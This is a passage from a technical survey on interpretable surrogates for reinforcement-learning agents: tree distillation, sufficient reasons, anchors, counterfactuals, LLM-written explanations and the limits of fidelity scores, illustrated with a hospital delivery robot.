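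DACP did better than the other two methods on most tasks. It reduced one CartPole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. The table shows some of its steps on the continuous-action version of LunarLander, where the network scored 262.

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
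| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves does better than the one with 116, so performance doesn't fall steadily as the tree shrinks. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes removes branches that fit the training data too closely. The returns also vary so much between runs that some of the differences could be due to chance.

Pruning by visit counts can be unsafe, because the least-visited node may be the one that stops the robot for a child. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so DACP checks the return. But if a danger arises once in 10,000 runs, the test runs will probably not include it, and removing the node will not appear to lower the return. VIPER gives such a state a large weight if it is in the data, but pruning by visit counts can still remove the resulting branch. Ringer and Tokic report neither fidelity nor tests with human readers.

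### Oblique tests and continuous actions

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it can need many thresholds where one test on a combination of features would do. The earlier braking test, 2v > d, is an example, where v is the robot's speed and d is its distance from an obstacle. The tree has to approximate this sloping boundary with a staircase. For speeds up to 2 metres per second, keeping the boundary within 25 cm of the right place takes eight speed bands. The tree then needs seven tests to find the band and eight to check the distance, one for each band. An oblique test, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, can represent the same boundary on its own.

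Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use oblique tests to copy networks whose actions are continuous, such as how much force to apply to a joint. Their method has four stages:

1. Run the network, group similar states into clusters, and generate new states by adding small random changes to the cluster centres. The network labels these states with its actions.
2. Grow a tree with oblique tests. Each leaf contains a linear formula for every action, rather than one fixed value.
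3. Merge neighbouring regions where a single formula is accurate enough, and shorten the conditions with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm.
4. Let the resulting rules act, as in DAgger, and add states where their actions differ greatly from the network's. Retrain until performance stops improving or no such states remain.

To choose each oblique test, the algorithm tries many random boundaries, then improves the best one if its error is still too high. A good boundary lets the linear formulas on either side match the network closely.

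The researchers compared ORCAID with ordinary trees on nine tasks, and also used DAgger to train the ordinary trees. The table gives returns as percentages of the network's return. Because two continuous actions are almost never exactly equal, the researchers measured fidelity by the mean squared difference between the tree's and the network's actions instead of counting identical actions. The table gives this difference in thousandths.

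| Task | ORCAID return | Tree return | ORCAID size | Tree size | ORCAID error | Tree error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% | 99% | 24 | 185 | 17 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 92% | 93% | 59 | 1,625 | 24 | 37 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% | 39% | 316 | 4,099 | 71 | 102 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% | 85% | 19 | 848 | 15 | 7 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% | 5% | 146 | 4,147 | 12 | 42 |
| Reacher | 80% | 56% | 457 | 3,328 | 3 | 7 |
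| Swimmer | 90% | 95% | 62 | 2,384 | 59 | 58 |
| Hopper | 89% | 17% | 720 | 4,238 | 51 | 56 |
| Half Cheetah | 78% | 47% | 3,215 | 6,032 | 51 | 72 |

ORCAID is smaller than the ordinary tree on every task and has a lower error on seven of the nine. However, trees with similar errors can perform very differently. On Hopper, the two errors are 51 and 56, but ORCAID earns 89% of the network's return and the ordinary tree earns only 17%.

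The size column exaggerates ORCAID's advantage. For ORCAID, size is the number of conditions and non-zero coefficients. For an ordinary tree, it is the number of features plus the depth, summed over all the leaves, so a test counts again for every leaf below it. A Mountain Car tree with eight leaves has a size of 40, although it contains only seven tests. The difference is still large, since by the same formula the ordinary Pendulum tree has at least 125 leaves, while ORCAID's has at most eight.

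The difference comes partly from the oblique tests and partly from the formulas in ORCAID's leaves. When the researchers replaced these formulas with fixed values on Pendulum, the return fell from 92% to 78% and the size rose from 59 to 67. The tree was still much smaller than an ordinary tree with a similar return, which had a size of about 200.

Without DAgger, ORCAID's return on Swimmer fell from 90% to 72%, but its return on Pendulum stayed at 92%. Copying the policy on a fixed set of states is therefore sometimes enough, though it is hard to know in advance when it will be.

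The smaller models are not necessarily easier to read. In Mountain Car, ORCAID can match the network's performance with two rules. But for Swimmer, a simulated chain of three links, the condition of one rule is

$$0.2\,m_1+0.7\,m_2+0.2\,v_x-0.6\,v_y+0.2\,\dot m_1>0.4,$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the angles of the two joints, ṁ₁ is how fast the first one turns, and vₓ and v_y are the velocities of the tip. If the condition holds, the force on the first joint is a weighted sum of seven features plus a constant. The researchers look at the largest weights and conclude that the rule applies when the swimmer is folded and about to push. This is a plausible summary, but someone who wants to predict the exact force still has to calculate both sums.

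Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models to judge readability. The models judged ORCAID more readable than ordinary trees on seven tasks and were evenly divided on Hopper and Half Cheetah. The researchers leave a study with people for future work, so these ratings don't establish that a supervisor would find the rules easier to read.

### Learning from the advantage function

DAgger, VIPER and ORCAID all need to query the original policy while the copy is learning. This is impossible if, for example, a company has kept the records of an old agent but can no longer run it. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) proposes a method that uses a fixed set of recorded runs, as long as the records include the Q-values.

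Their method, EXPLAIN, uses the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse an action is than following the original. It looks for a simple policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)\Big]-\eta\sum_{s,a}\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_E(a|s)\big)^2,$$

where π_E is the original. The first term penalises costly mistakes, and the second penalises any difference from the original. The number η sets the balance between them. For the delivery robot near a person, moving has an advantage of −60. If waiting is as safe as stopping, its advantage is 0, so the first term doesn't penalise it. VIPER's weight, by contrast, makes both mistakes equally important.

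EXPLAIN doesn't produce a tree. Its policy calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and turns these sums into probabilities. The paper suggests decision rules as a possible extension. It tests the method on a pendulum task with 100 actions, on Mountain Car with 50 actions and on financial trading. It shows the returns in charts and gives no fidelity scores.

On the pendulum task, adding the advantage term gave a higher and more consistent return than copying alone. But the researchers designed the task so that many different actions have the same effect, which favours a method that ignores harmless differences. On Mountain Car, copying alone was enough.

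In the trading test, the weights revealed a simple rule: buy if buy orders outnumber sell orders at the best current prices, and sell if the reverse is true. This rule makes a profit only because the test has no transaction costs. A supervisor who read it would know to ask about those costs before letting the agent trade.

A fixed set of runs also brings back the original problem, because it may not contain the states that the copy will reach. The researchers prove a very loose limit on how much return the copy can lose. If rewards count 0.99 times as much with each further step, the limit allows a loss of about 50 out of a highest possible return of 100, even when the action probabilities differ by a total of 0.01.

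### Deploying the tree or only showing it

Once engineers have a tree, they can let it control the agent in place of the network. The tree's rules are then the ones the agent actually follows, and any proof about the tree applies to the deployed agent if the model of its surroundings is accurate. Engineers can also repair the agent by editing the tree, as Bastani and colleagues did in Pong. However, the tree may perform worse than the network. On Walker2d, it earned less than half of the network's return.

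Alternatively, the network can remain in control while the supervisor sees the tree, but then proofs about the tree don't apply to the agent. In simplified Pong, the network handled the situation in which the tree missed the ball, but Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether it fails in others. After the tree is repaired, a supervisor could see a tree that provably never loses while a network whose faults are unknown plays the game.

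A proof about the tree carries over to the network only if the two agree in every state the proof covers, so high fidelity isn't enough. Converting the network exactly would guarantee this agreement, but the tree would usually be much larger.

How a tree should be trained also depends on whether it will replace the black box or explain it, a distinction Bewley makes. DAgger's data, and its choice of the tree that does best in validation, suit a tree that will control the agent. A tree that only explains the network should match it in the states the network reaches. In one of Ringer and Tokic's tests on LunarLander, the tree earned 233 and its network 149. This tree would be a good replacement, but a supervisor who relied on it as an explanation would expect the network to land better than it does.

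Engineers can also let rules control the agent in only some states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules that ORCAID had extracted and reversed some of their conditions. For instance, a rule for a joint bent one way would now apply when the joint was bent the other way. These rules overrode the network wherever their conditions held. This increased the return on several tasks, which showed that the network had not fully learned the symmetry of the agent's body. The supervisor can read exactly what the agent will do in the states that such a rule covers, but the network still controls the agent in all other states.

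## How can one decision be explained by one rule?

We can explain to a supervisor why the robot stopped just now by giving the route that the current state takes through a tree, but this route can include conditions that don't matter. For example, the delivery robot's tree that checks the path first gives "path blocked AND person near, so stop." This is true, but "person near" would have been enough.

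### Needless conditions in a tree

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) counts a condition as needless if the route's other conditions still contradict every route that leads to a different outcome. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, measured how common such conditions are. In trees with at most six levels, trained on 30 public datasets, the share of routes with a needless condition ranged from 0% to 86%. On larger datasets, some routes had over seven times as many needless features as necessary ones.

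Algorithms that search for the best small tree also produce trees with needless conditions. In published examples, between 55% and 75% of the routes contained them. One route in a tree for tic-tac-toe tests five squares, although two of them are enough to determine the prediction.

Some redundancy in a tree's routes is unavoidable. Suppose a robot stops if any of ten alarms is on. A tree has to check the alarms one at a time, in whatever order, so its longest route to "stop" lists nine alarms that are off and one that is on. The last condition is enough to explain the stop. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens for any number of features, so a route can be longer than the actual reason by any number of conditions.

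### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a set of conditions that fixes the decision whatever the values of the other features, and that no longer does so without any one of its conditions. For a policy π in state v, a set of features X fixes the decision if

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i\in X}x_i=v_i\Big)\Rightarrow \pi(x)=\pi(v).$$

In words, every state x that agrees with v on the features in X gets the same action as v. Izza and colleagues define this for classifiers, but an action can take the place of a category.

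One decision can have several sufficient reasons. For example, a textbook decision tree predicts whether somebody will read or skip an online post. It predicts "skip" for a long follow-up post by an unknown author. "The post is long" is a sufficient reason, and so is "the post is a follow-up AND the author is unknown". Neither contains a needless condition, but only the first is as short as possible.

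A program can find a sufficient reason as follows:

1. Start with every condition that holds in the current state.
2. Leave one out, and search for a state that meets the remaining conditions but gets a different action.
3. If such a state exists, put the condition back. Otherwise, leave it out for good.
4. Do the same with each of the other conditions.

For a tree, the search only needs to check the leaves with other actions. In the delivery robot's tree, "person near" contradicts the routes to both "wait" and "move", so the program can drop "path blocked". It can't drop "person near", because the robot waits at a blocked path when nobody is near.

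The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the tree, and it averaged a few milliseconds in Izza and colleagues' tests. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

If the reason contains numbers, the definition above gives conditions such as "the obstacle is exactly 20 cm away", from which a supervisor can learn little about other situations. Izza and colleagues therefore also define reasons that use the ranges in the tree's tests. For example, in a tree that predicts rearrest, the reason for one prediction about a 20-year-old includes "aged 25 or under" instead of "aged 20".

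A neural network has no leaves to go through, so the second step needs a solver such as Z3 or Reluplex. Each condition requires a separate search, which can be very slow, as Bastani and colleagues found with a Pong-playing network. Engineers could instead find the reason in a surrogate tree within milliseconds, but the guarantee would then apply to the tree, not the network.

A guarantee over all inputs also covers inputs that never occur. If the features allow a robot to be docked at its charger and moving at the same time, the reason may need an extra condition just to exclude that case.

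### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replace the guarantee with an estimate, which makes the method usable with any black box. An anchor is a rule that applies to the current case and almost always gives the same output as the model in other cases where it applies. For a rule A, a model f, the current case x and a distribution D of similar cases, its precision and coverage are

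$$\text{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\cdot|A)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(z)=f(x)\}\big],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[A(z)\big].$$

A rule's precision is its fidelity in the cases where it applies, which *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) calls local sufficiency. Its coverage is the share of cases where it applies.

The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. To estimate a rule's precision, it generates cases that satisfy the rule and runs the model on them, using more samples for rules that are hard to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach 95% precision with enough statistical confidence. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code looks for the shortest rule instead, since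 short rules tend to cover more. Each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes in the original tests. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the method by reusing and adapting earlier rules, which could help with an agent that makes thousands of decisions.

Like fidelity, precision depends on the distribution, and so does the rule that the search returns. Suppose the delivery robot is moving, and the similar cases come from the night shift's 1,000 logged states. In 20 of these, a person is near and the path is clear, and in 100, the path is blocked and nobody is near. To test a rule, the method fixes the rule's conditions and takes all other values from a random logged state. The empty rule for "move" has a precision of 88%, "no person near" has 90%, and "path not blocked" has 98%. The last rule passes the threshold, so the explanation is "If the path is not blocked, move."

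During visiting hours, people are near in 40% of states, so the same rule has a precision of only 60% and the method would have to add "no person near", even though the robot and its decision are the same. A solver would reject the shorter rule even for the night shift, because a single state with a person near refutes it.

*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares anchors with sufficient reasons from a solver-based tool on models that combine many trees. The sufficient reasons almost always had a precision of 1, while the anchors stayed above their threshold of 0.95.

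High precision often comes with narrow coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for three types of model on three datasets. Average precision on new cases was between 93% and 100%, but average coverage ranged from 1% for a neural network that predicts rearrest to 29% for a model of loan repayment.

They also tested anchors with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases, but could answer "I don't know". The test compared anchors with LIME, which explains a prediction by approximating the model near that case with a weighted sum of features. The table gives results before any explanation and after one explanation.

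| Task | Correct: none | Correct: LIME | Correct: anchor | Answered: none | Answered: LIME | Answered: anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% | 68% | 100% | 80% | 89% | 43% |
| Rearrest | 83% | 98% | 98% | 64% | 55% | 25% |
| Questions about a photo | 62% | 58% | 93% | 40% | 72% | 32% |

"Correct" is the share of answered cases that the students got right. On the income task, they gave about 61 right and 28 wrong answers per 100 cases with LIME, and 43 right and none wrong with an anchor. Which is better depends on whether the supervisor can tolerate a wrong prediction. With a second explanation, the share correct on this task fell to 87% for anchors and rose to 90% for LIME.

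Anchors are least informative for borderline decisions. For one person, a model gave a 57% probability of an income above $50,000, and the anchor needed 9 of the person's 12 features. A supervisor can infer from such a rule that the decision was close, but the rule hardly applies to anyone else. Two anchors with different outputs can also apply to the same new case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user when this happens and perhaps raising the threshold.

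Anchors explain a model after training. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, instead train a classifier to choose a rule for each case and predict from that rule alone, so the rule is faithful by construction. Each rule has a confidence score,

$$p(y|\alpha)\approx\frac{\hat p\,n+\beta}{n+K\beta},$$

where n is the number of training cases that satisfy the rule α, p̂ is the share of those with label y, K is the number of categories, and β is a learned number that lowers confidence in rules with few cases. With two categories and β = 1, a rule that is right in 9 of 10 cases scores 83%, while one that is right in 900 of 1,000 scores 90%. Unlike an anchor's precision, this score measures agreement with the data's labels and not with a model. A neural network still chooses the rule, and the rule doesn't explain that choice.

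### The smallest change that alters the action

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the state that would alter the action, for example "If no one were near, the robot would move." Izza and colleagues study a related idea, the contrastive explanation, which is a smallest set of features whose values would have to change to alter the outcome. Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If they shared none, the outcome could change while the reason still held, so the reason would not be sufficient. A tree has at most one contrastive explanation for each route to a different outcome, so a program can list them all quickly.

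*STACHE* (2025) applies counterfactuals to agents trained by reinforcement learning. For one action in one state, it gives the smallest changes to the state that would alter the action. It also gives a robustness region, the set of nearby states in which the action stays the same, which indicates how stable the decision is. Suppose the delivery robot has stopped for a person on a clear path, and "nearby" means differing in one predicate. The robot would still stop if the path were blocked, so the state with a blocked path belongs to the region. It would move if the person were removed, so the state without the person does not. If the robot is waiting at a blocked path with nobody near, clearing the path or adding a person would alter its action, so the region contains only the current state.

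When the inputs are numbers, the smallest change that would alter a decision depends on the units. At distances of a metre or more, the braking robot from earlier brakes if 2v − d exceeds 0.5, so it brakes when it is driving at 2 metres per second, 3 metres from an obstacle. It would not brake if the obstacle were half a metre further away, or if it were driving a quarter of a metre per second slower. Somebody has to decide how to compare metres with metres per second before a program can pick the smaller change.

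In a task with many steps, a state can also have features close to those of the current state but be impossible to reach. "If the battery were full, the robot would continue" may be true, but it doesn't help a supervisor if the corridor has no charger. Saulières lists several counterfactual methods for learned agents, including RACCER (2024), which searches for counterfactuals that are reachable and certain.

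### From a route through a tree to a sentence

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn a tree's route into prose. They fit a tree to the agent's behaviour with DAgger, take the route that the current state follows through it, and use a template to turn the route's conditions into short sentences. The language model receives these sentences along with the agent's action, a description of the task and three examples of good explanations.

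The researchers studied the method most closely in a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. The agents follow one of three hand-written strategies, so the researchers know what a correct explanation should include. With "Search", the agents explore every room before doing anything else. With "Rescue", they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. With "Fixed", they ignore both and move in a set pattern. The table gives the fidelity of the trees over 5,000 runs.

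| Agent | Search | Rescue | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 87.7% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Engineer | 82.9% | 96.4% | 100% |

Fidelity was lower in two other tasks, at 77.9% for the game Pacman and 75.0% for BabyAI, where an agent has to find a red ball among other objects. The system gives an explanation only if the tree and the agent choose the same action. This prevents it from explaining an action the agent didn't take, but leaves about one in six of the searching engineer's decisions unexplained. Even when the tree and the agent choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons.

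The routes can be very long. One example in the prompt has 32 conditions, most of them about rooms without rubble or without the engineer. A human expert's explanation of this route mentions only one condition, rubble in a room two squares to the east, and adds that the engineer seems to be looking for rubble to remove. The route also includes rubble in another room, which the explanation leaves out. The expert therefore selected a condition and attributed a purpose to the agent, and the tree doesn't directly support either step. The pipeline doesn't check whether the selected condition is sufficient, although this would take only milliseconds for a tree.

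An expert checked 20 explanations by GPT-4, a language model from 2023, for each row and method in the table. The figures are the share of explanations that identified the agent's strategy. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote some explanations from a sample of the agent's past states and actions, and others from only the current state and action. In ambiguous states, "Search" and "Rescue" lead to the same action now but different actions next.

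| Strategy and situation | Tree route | Past actions | Current state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, immediate goal | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, distant goal | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search, immediate goal | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the route, GPT-4 tended to describe the agent as following "Rescue", presumably because rescuing is sensible in such a task. The route corrected this but was less useful for details. When a searching agent was heading for a distant room, only 25% of the explanations named the right room. When a rescuing agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 40% of cases with the route and 75% with past actions. The route did worse here because it contains only the tests behind the current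 action.

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports how often explanations contained hallucinations, meaning invented facts or reasoning. Depending on the situation, hallucinations appeared in 0% to 15% of explanations based on the route and 12% to 60% of those based on the current state alone. Newer language models may hallucinate less, but they would still receive the same tree, including its errors.

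In the 2025 study, 29 people, mostly university students, watched an agent move and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation and predicted again. Prose based on the route led to better predictions than no explanation, prose based on past actions, or a plain list of the route's conditions. The odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 18 times as high, although the paper's main text and appendix differ on which of the three ratios belongs to which comparison. The study found no clear difference between the route-based prose and explanations by a human expert, but only 16 pairs of answers differed between the two, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

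People may have done better with the prose than with the plain list because the prose was shorter. The list contained every condition on the route, including any needless ones. Comparing the prose with a list cut down to a sufficient reason would have been a fairer test of whether people need prose.

Participants preferred the route-based prose to the list, but preferred the human expert's explanations to both. They had no clear preference between route-based prose and prose based on past actions, even though the prose based on past actions was often wrong about the strategy. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have fitted another. Participants also couldn't reliably identify hallucinations. In the 2023 study, by contrast, 40 participants preferred the route-based explanations to those based on past actions.

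In the 2023 version, ten people could also ask the language model follow-up questions, including what the agent would do if some feature were different. They found this helpful mainly when the agent explored first, which they hadn't expected. But the language model answers these what-if questions without running the agent or the tree in the changed state. The route covers only the branches that the current state takes, so an answer about any other branch is a guess.

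## When does a short rule misdescribe the agent?

A surrogate can describe most of an agent's behaviour correctly and still leave out the most important part. The delivery robot's poor surrogate, "If path blocked, wait; otherwise, move", is wrong only when a person is near, but that includes every time the robot stops. If a person is near in 1% of states, the surrogate still has 99% fidelity.

Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, call fidelity arguably the most important property of an explanation. But fidelity is averaged over states, so a rare state has almost no effect on it. A fidelity score also needs to be compared with a baseline, because if the path is blocked in another 9% of states, the claim that the robot always moves already scores 90%.

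A surrogate's score for matching an agent is meaningless if the agent always takes the same action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, fitted trees and formulas to networks that play two Atari games. In both games, one of the training methods produced such an agent. Every surrogate matched it, so the researchers rightly disregard these results.

### From single steps to whole runs

A nurse who walks beside the robot needs the surrogate to be right many times in a row. If it agrees with the robot in 98% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that a run of 50 steps contains no disagreement is

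$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36.$$

About 64% of runs therefore contain at least one wrong prediction. To keep 95% of runs free of wrong predictions, the surrogate would need about 99.9% fidelity.

Real errors are rarely independent, because a person who is near at one step is usually still near at the next. If the surrogate's errors always come ten in a row and its fidelity is still 98%, only about one run in ten contains an error, but in that run the surrogate is wrong for ten steps. The nurse would experience this surrogate very differently from one with independent errors, although both have the same fidelity.

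When the surrogate acts in place of the network, its fidelity is a poor guide to its return. On LunarLander, Qian and colleagues trained a decision tree and logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action, to copy the same network. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return. A linear formula that copied a different network did far worse, because its errors accumulated until the lander crashed.

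*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a similar mismatch on Atari games. A tree with 54.7% fidelity outperformed the agent it copied, while a logistic regression with 82.9% fidelity performed poorly. This evidence is weaker because the two surrogates copied different agents in different games.

A short rule can closely match an agent on recorded states and still misdescribe how it moves. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree copies a network that balances a pole by pushing a cart. The tree's forces closely follow the network's on the same recorded states, but when the tree controls the cart, it switches rapidly between a few levels of force, while the network adjusts smoothly.

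### When the environment changes

The choice of states affects fidelity, as in the earlier comparison of the robot's night shift and visiting hours. For a local surrogate, someone must also decide which states count as nearby. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) notes that "nearby" could mean a small numerical distance or, for images, membership of the same class.

In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) fitted surrogate rule sets to neural networks that predict reoffending on bail, graduation from high school and diabetes. They then tested the rules on people from a different state, school district or county.

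The researchers compared an existing method, MUSE, with their own, ROPE. ROPE looks for the explanation E that does best under the worst of many small changes to the data:

$$\min_E\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\delta}\big[\ell(E(x),B(x))\big].$$

Here B is the black box, ℓ penalises disagreement, and p_δ is the original distribution of cases after a shift δ. The set Δ contains shifts that change a few features by a limited amount. For rules, the algorithm tries a sample of shifts and uses the worst one. The table gives fidelity in the original place and then in the new one.

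| Data | MUSE | ROPE, one rule set | ROPE, a rule set for each subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75% → 59% | 64% → 61% | 82% → 77% |
| Graduation | 66% → 51% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 71% |
| Diabetes | 79% → 61% | 73% → 69% | 84% → 78% |

ROPE's rules lose much less fidelity, but on the bail data this is partly because the single rule set starts with lower fidelity. In the new state, that rule set is only two percentage points better than MUSE. Separate rule sets for each subgroup do best everywhere, but a supervisor has more to read. ROPE also protects only against the kinds of shift in Δ, which may not include a new type of corridor.

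A steady fidelity score can be misleading too. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear formula to a network trained on middle-income areas to predict Californian house prices. Fidelity, the share of the variation in the network's output that the formula reproduced, was about 0.65 for middle-income areas and 0.289 for the lowest-income areas. It stayed at about 0.65 for the highest-income areas, but the network's own typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, so monitoring fidelity alone would have missed the network's failure there.

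### The same actions for different reasons

Suppose the hospital's corridor lights switch on whenever somebody walks by. The robot's network has learned to stop when the lights are on, while the surrogate gives the rule "If person near, stop". As long as the lights work, the network and the surrogate agree in every state. If a bulb fails, the robot drives on towards a person, even though the surrogate predicts it will stop.

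Lakkaraju and colleagues make the general point that if two features always have the same value, an explanation based on one has perfect fidelity to a black box that uses only the other. More data from the same corridor can't show which feature the agent uses. An engineer has to separate the features, for instance by switching on the lights in an empty corridor.

ROPE's worst-case test does something similar in software. Suppose the explanation's worst error under the permitted shifts is at most ε on average over the data. If one feature then changes by a permitted amount, the resulting changes in the explanation's output and the black box's output differ by at most 2ε on average, because the explanation's average error is at most ε before the change and at most ε after it.

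The researchers also tested whether this helps recover the black box's actual rules. They used black boxes that were rule sets, so they knew the correct rules, and fitted explanations to data from the other place. On the bail data, MUSE recovered 4.39 of the black box's rules on average, and ROPE with several rule sets recovered 6.25.

### A different tree each time

Correlated features also make surrogates unstable. When two tests separate the actions almost equally well, swapping a few cases in the sample can change which test goes at the top of a tree. Every test below it may then change too. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) point out that trees vary most near the bottom, which is where people usually look for the explanation of a single decision.

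Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured this instability on medical data. For each dataset, they trained one black box and fitted 100 surrogates to it, each on a new random sample of 1,000 artificial cases labelled by the black box. The trees had at most three levels, and the rule lists had at most three rules. Two trees counted as the same if they tested the same features in the same places, even if the thresholds differed.

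The researchers then enlarged the sample until a new sample would probably give the same result. The table shows how often the most common structure appeared.

| Surrogate | With 1,000 cases | With enough cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, mammography | 44% | 100% |
| Tree, breast cancer | 11% | 94% |
| Rule list, mammography | 21% | 94% |
| Rule list, breast cancer | 33% | 100% |

The most common mammography rule list also changed. The list that was most common at first appeared in only 1% of the larger samples, and the one that replaced it has the same three conditions in a different order.

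The number of cases needed to separate the best surrogate from one rival is roughly

$$n>\frac{2Z_\alpha^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

where d is the difference between their average errors, σ is how much that difference varies from case to case, and Z_α is 1.645 for a 5% risk of choosing the rival next time. If σ is 0.2 and d is 0.01, about 2,200 cases are enough. If d is 0.001, the number rises to about 216,000, which is more than the researchers' limit of 100,000. The closest rivals are therefore the hardest to rule out.

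McTavish and colleagues showed that trees with different structures can compute the same function, so some of this instability is harmless. A reproducible tree can still be wrong about the agent's reasons. In the corridor with automatic lights, for example, a larger sample could lead the tree-fitting method to select "person near" every time.

Many different models can have similar accuracy, which is known as the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. Ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9.3 × 10²⁰ trees with up to four levels, but *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents a method that lists all the good ones. It saves time by skipping large groups of trees that it proves contain no good ones. With the agent's actions as labels,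 engineers could use such a list to check whether all good surrogates test for people or only some do. Without such a check, a supervisor should remember that someone may have chosen the surrogate because it makes the agent look good.

### Is a tested approximation enough?

Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere. Exact conversions such as NN2Rules avoid this problem, but their output is often too long to read. Critics can therefore argue that a surrogate short enough to read explains its own decisions rather than the agent's.

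*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies that science has always relied on simplifications, and that an approximation can justify a belief if its users acknowledge its limits and test it against evidence. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) similarly argues that a useful explanation is itself a simpler model, which researchers should validate by testing what happens when conditions change. Both papers are mainly about models that help scientists study nature, rather than agents.

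Oh later limited this defence in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026). Oh and Jin accept that reliable predictions justify using a model to predict, but argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it don't establish how the phenomenon itself works. Scientists need other evidence for that, such as experiments on the phenomenon.

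A supervisor is trying to understand the agent rather than the world, but the same reasoning applies. A surrogate can reliably predict the agent's actions without working the way the agent does. Whether this matters depends on what the supervisor wants to do.

The defenders are right about prediction in familiar conditions. A nurse who wants to know whether the robot will stop doesn't need to know whether it responds to people or to lights. The surrogate only has to pass tests in the situations the nurse will meet, including the rare ones.

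The critics have the better argument when the goal is to find faults. If the robot fails to stop for a person under a broken light, an engineer who trusts the rule "If person near, stop" will check the part that detects people, when the fault is that the network relies on the lights. The surrogate can still help the engineer choose what to test, but only an experiment on the robot can confirm the cause.

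Approving the robot for a new ward is harder. The supervisor wants to predict how it will behave there, but features that occurred together in the old ward may not in the new one. Good scores from the old ward are therefore not enough, and the supervisor needs either tests in the new ward or evidence about what the robot responds to.

### How a length limit removes exceptions

Limiting a surrogate's length makes it easier to read, but also affects which behaviour the supervisor sees. Suppose a more capable delivery robot moves in 83.9% of states and has five exceptions, no two of which apply at once. The table adds these exceptions to a rule list in the order that raises fidelity fastest.

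| Lines in list | Line added | Share of states | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Otherwise, move | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 2 | If path blocked, wait | 9% | 92.9% |
| 3 | If door closed, call for help | 4% | 96.9% |
| 4 | If battery low, go to charger | 2% | 98.9% |
| 5 | If person near, stop | 1% | 99.9% |
| 6 | If fire alarm on, pull over | 0.1% | 100% |

The most faithful list of at most four lines leaves out the person and the fire alarm. Although its fidelity is high, at 98.9%, its last line implies that the robot keeps moving in both situations.

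Common methods for fitting rule sets have this preference built in. The version that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe chooses a rule set E by solving

$$\max_E\ \lambda\,\text{cover}(E)-\text{disagree}(E)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |E|\le\alpha.$$

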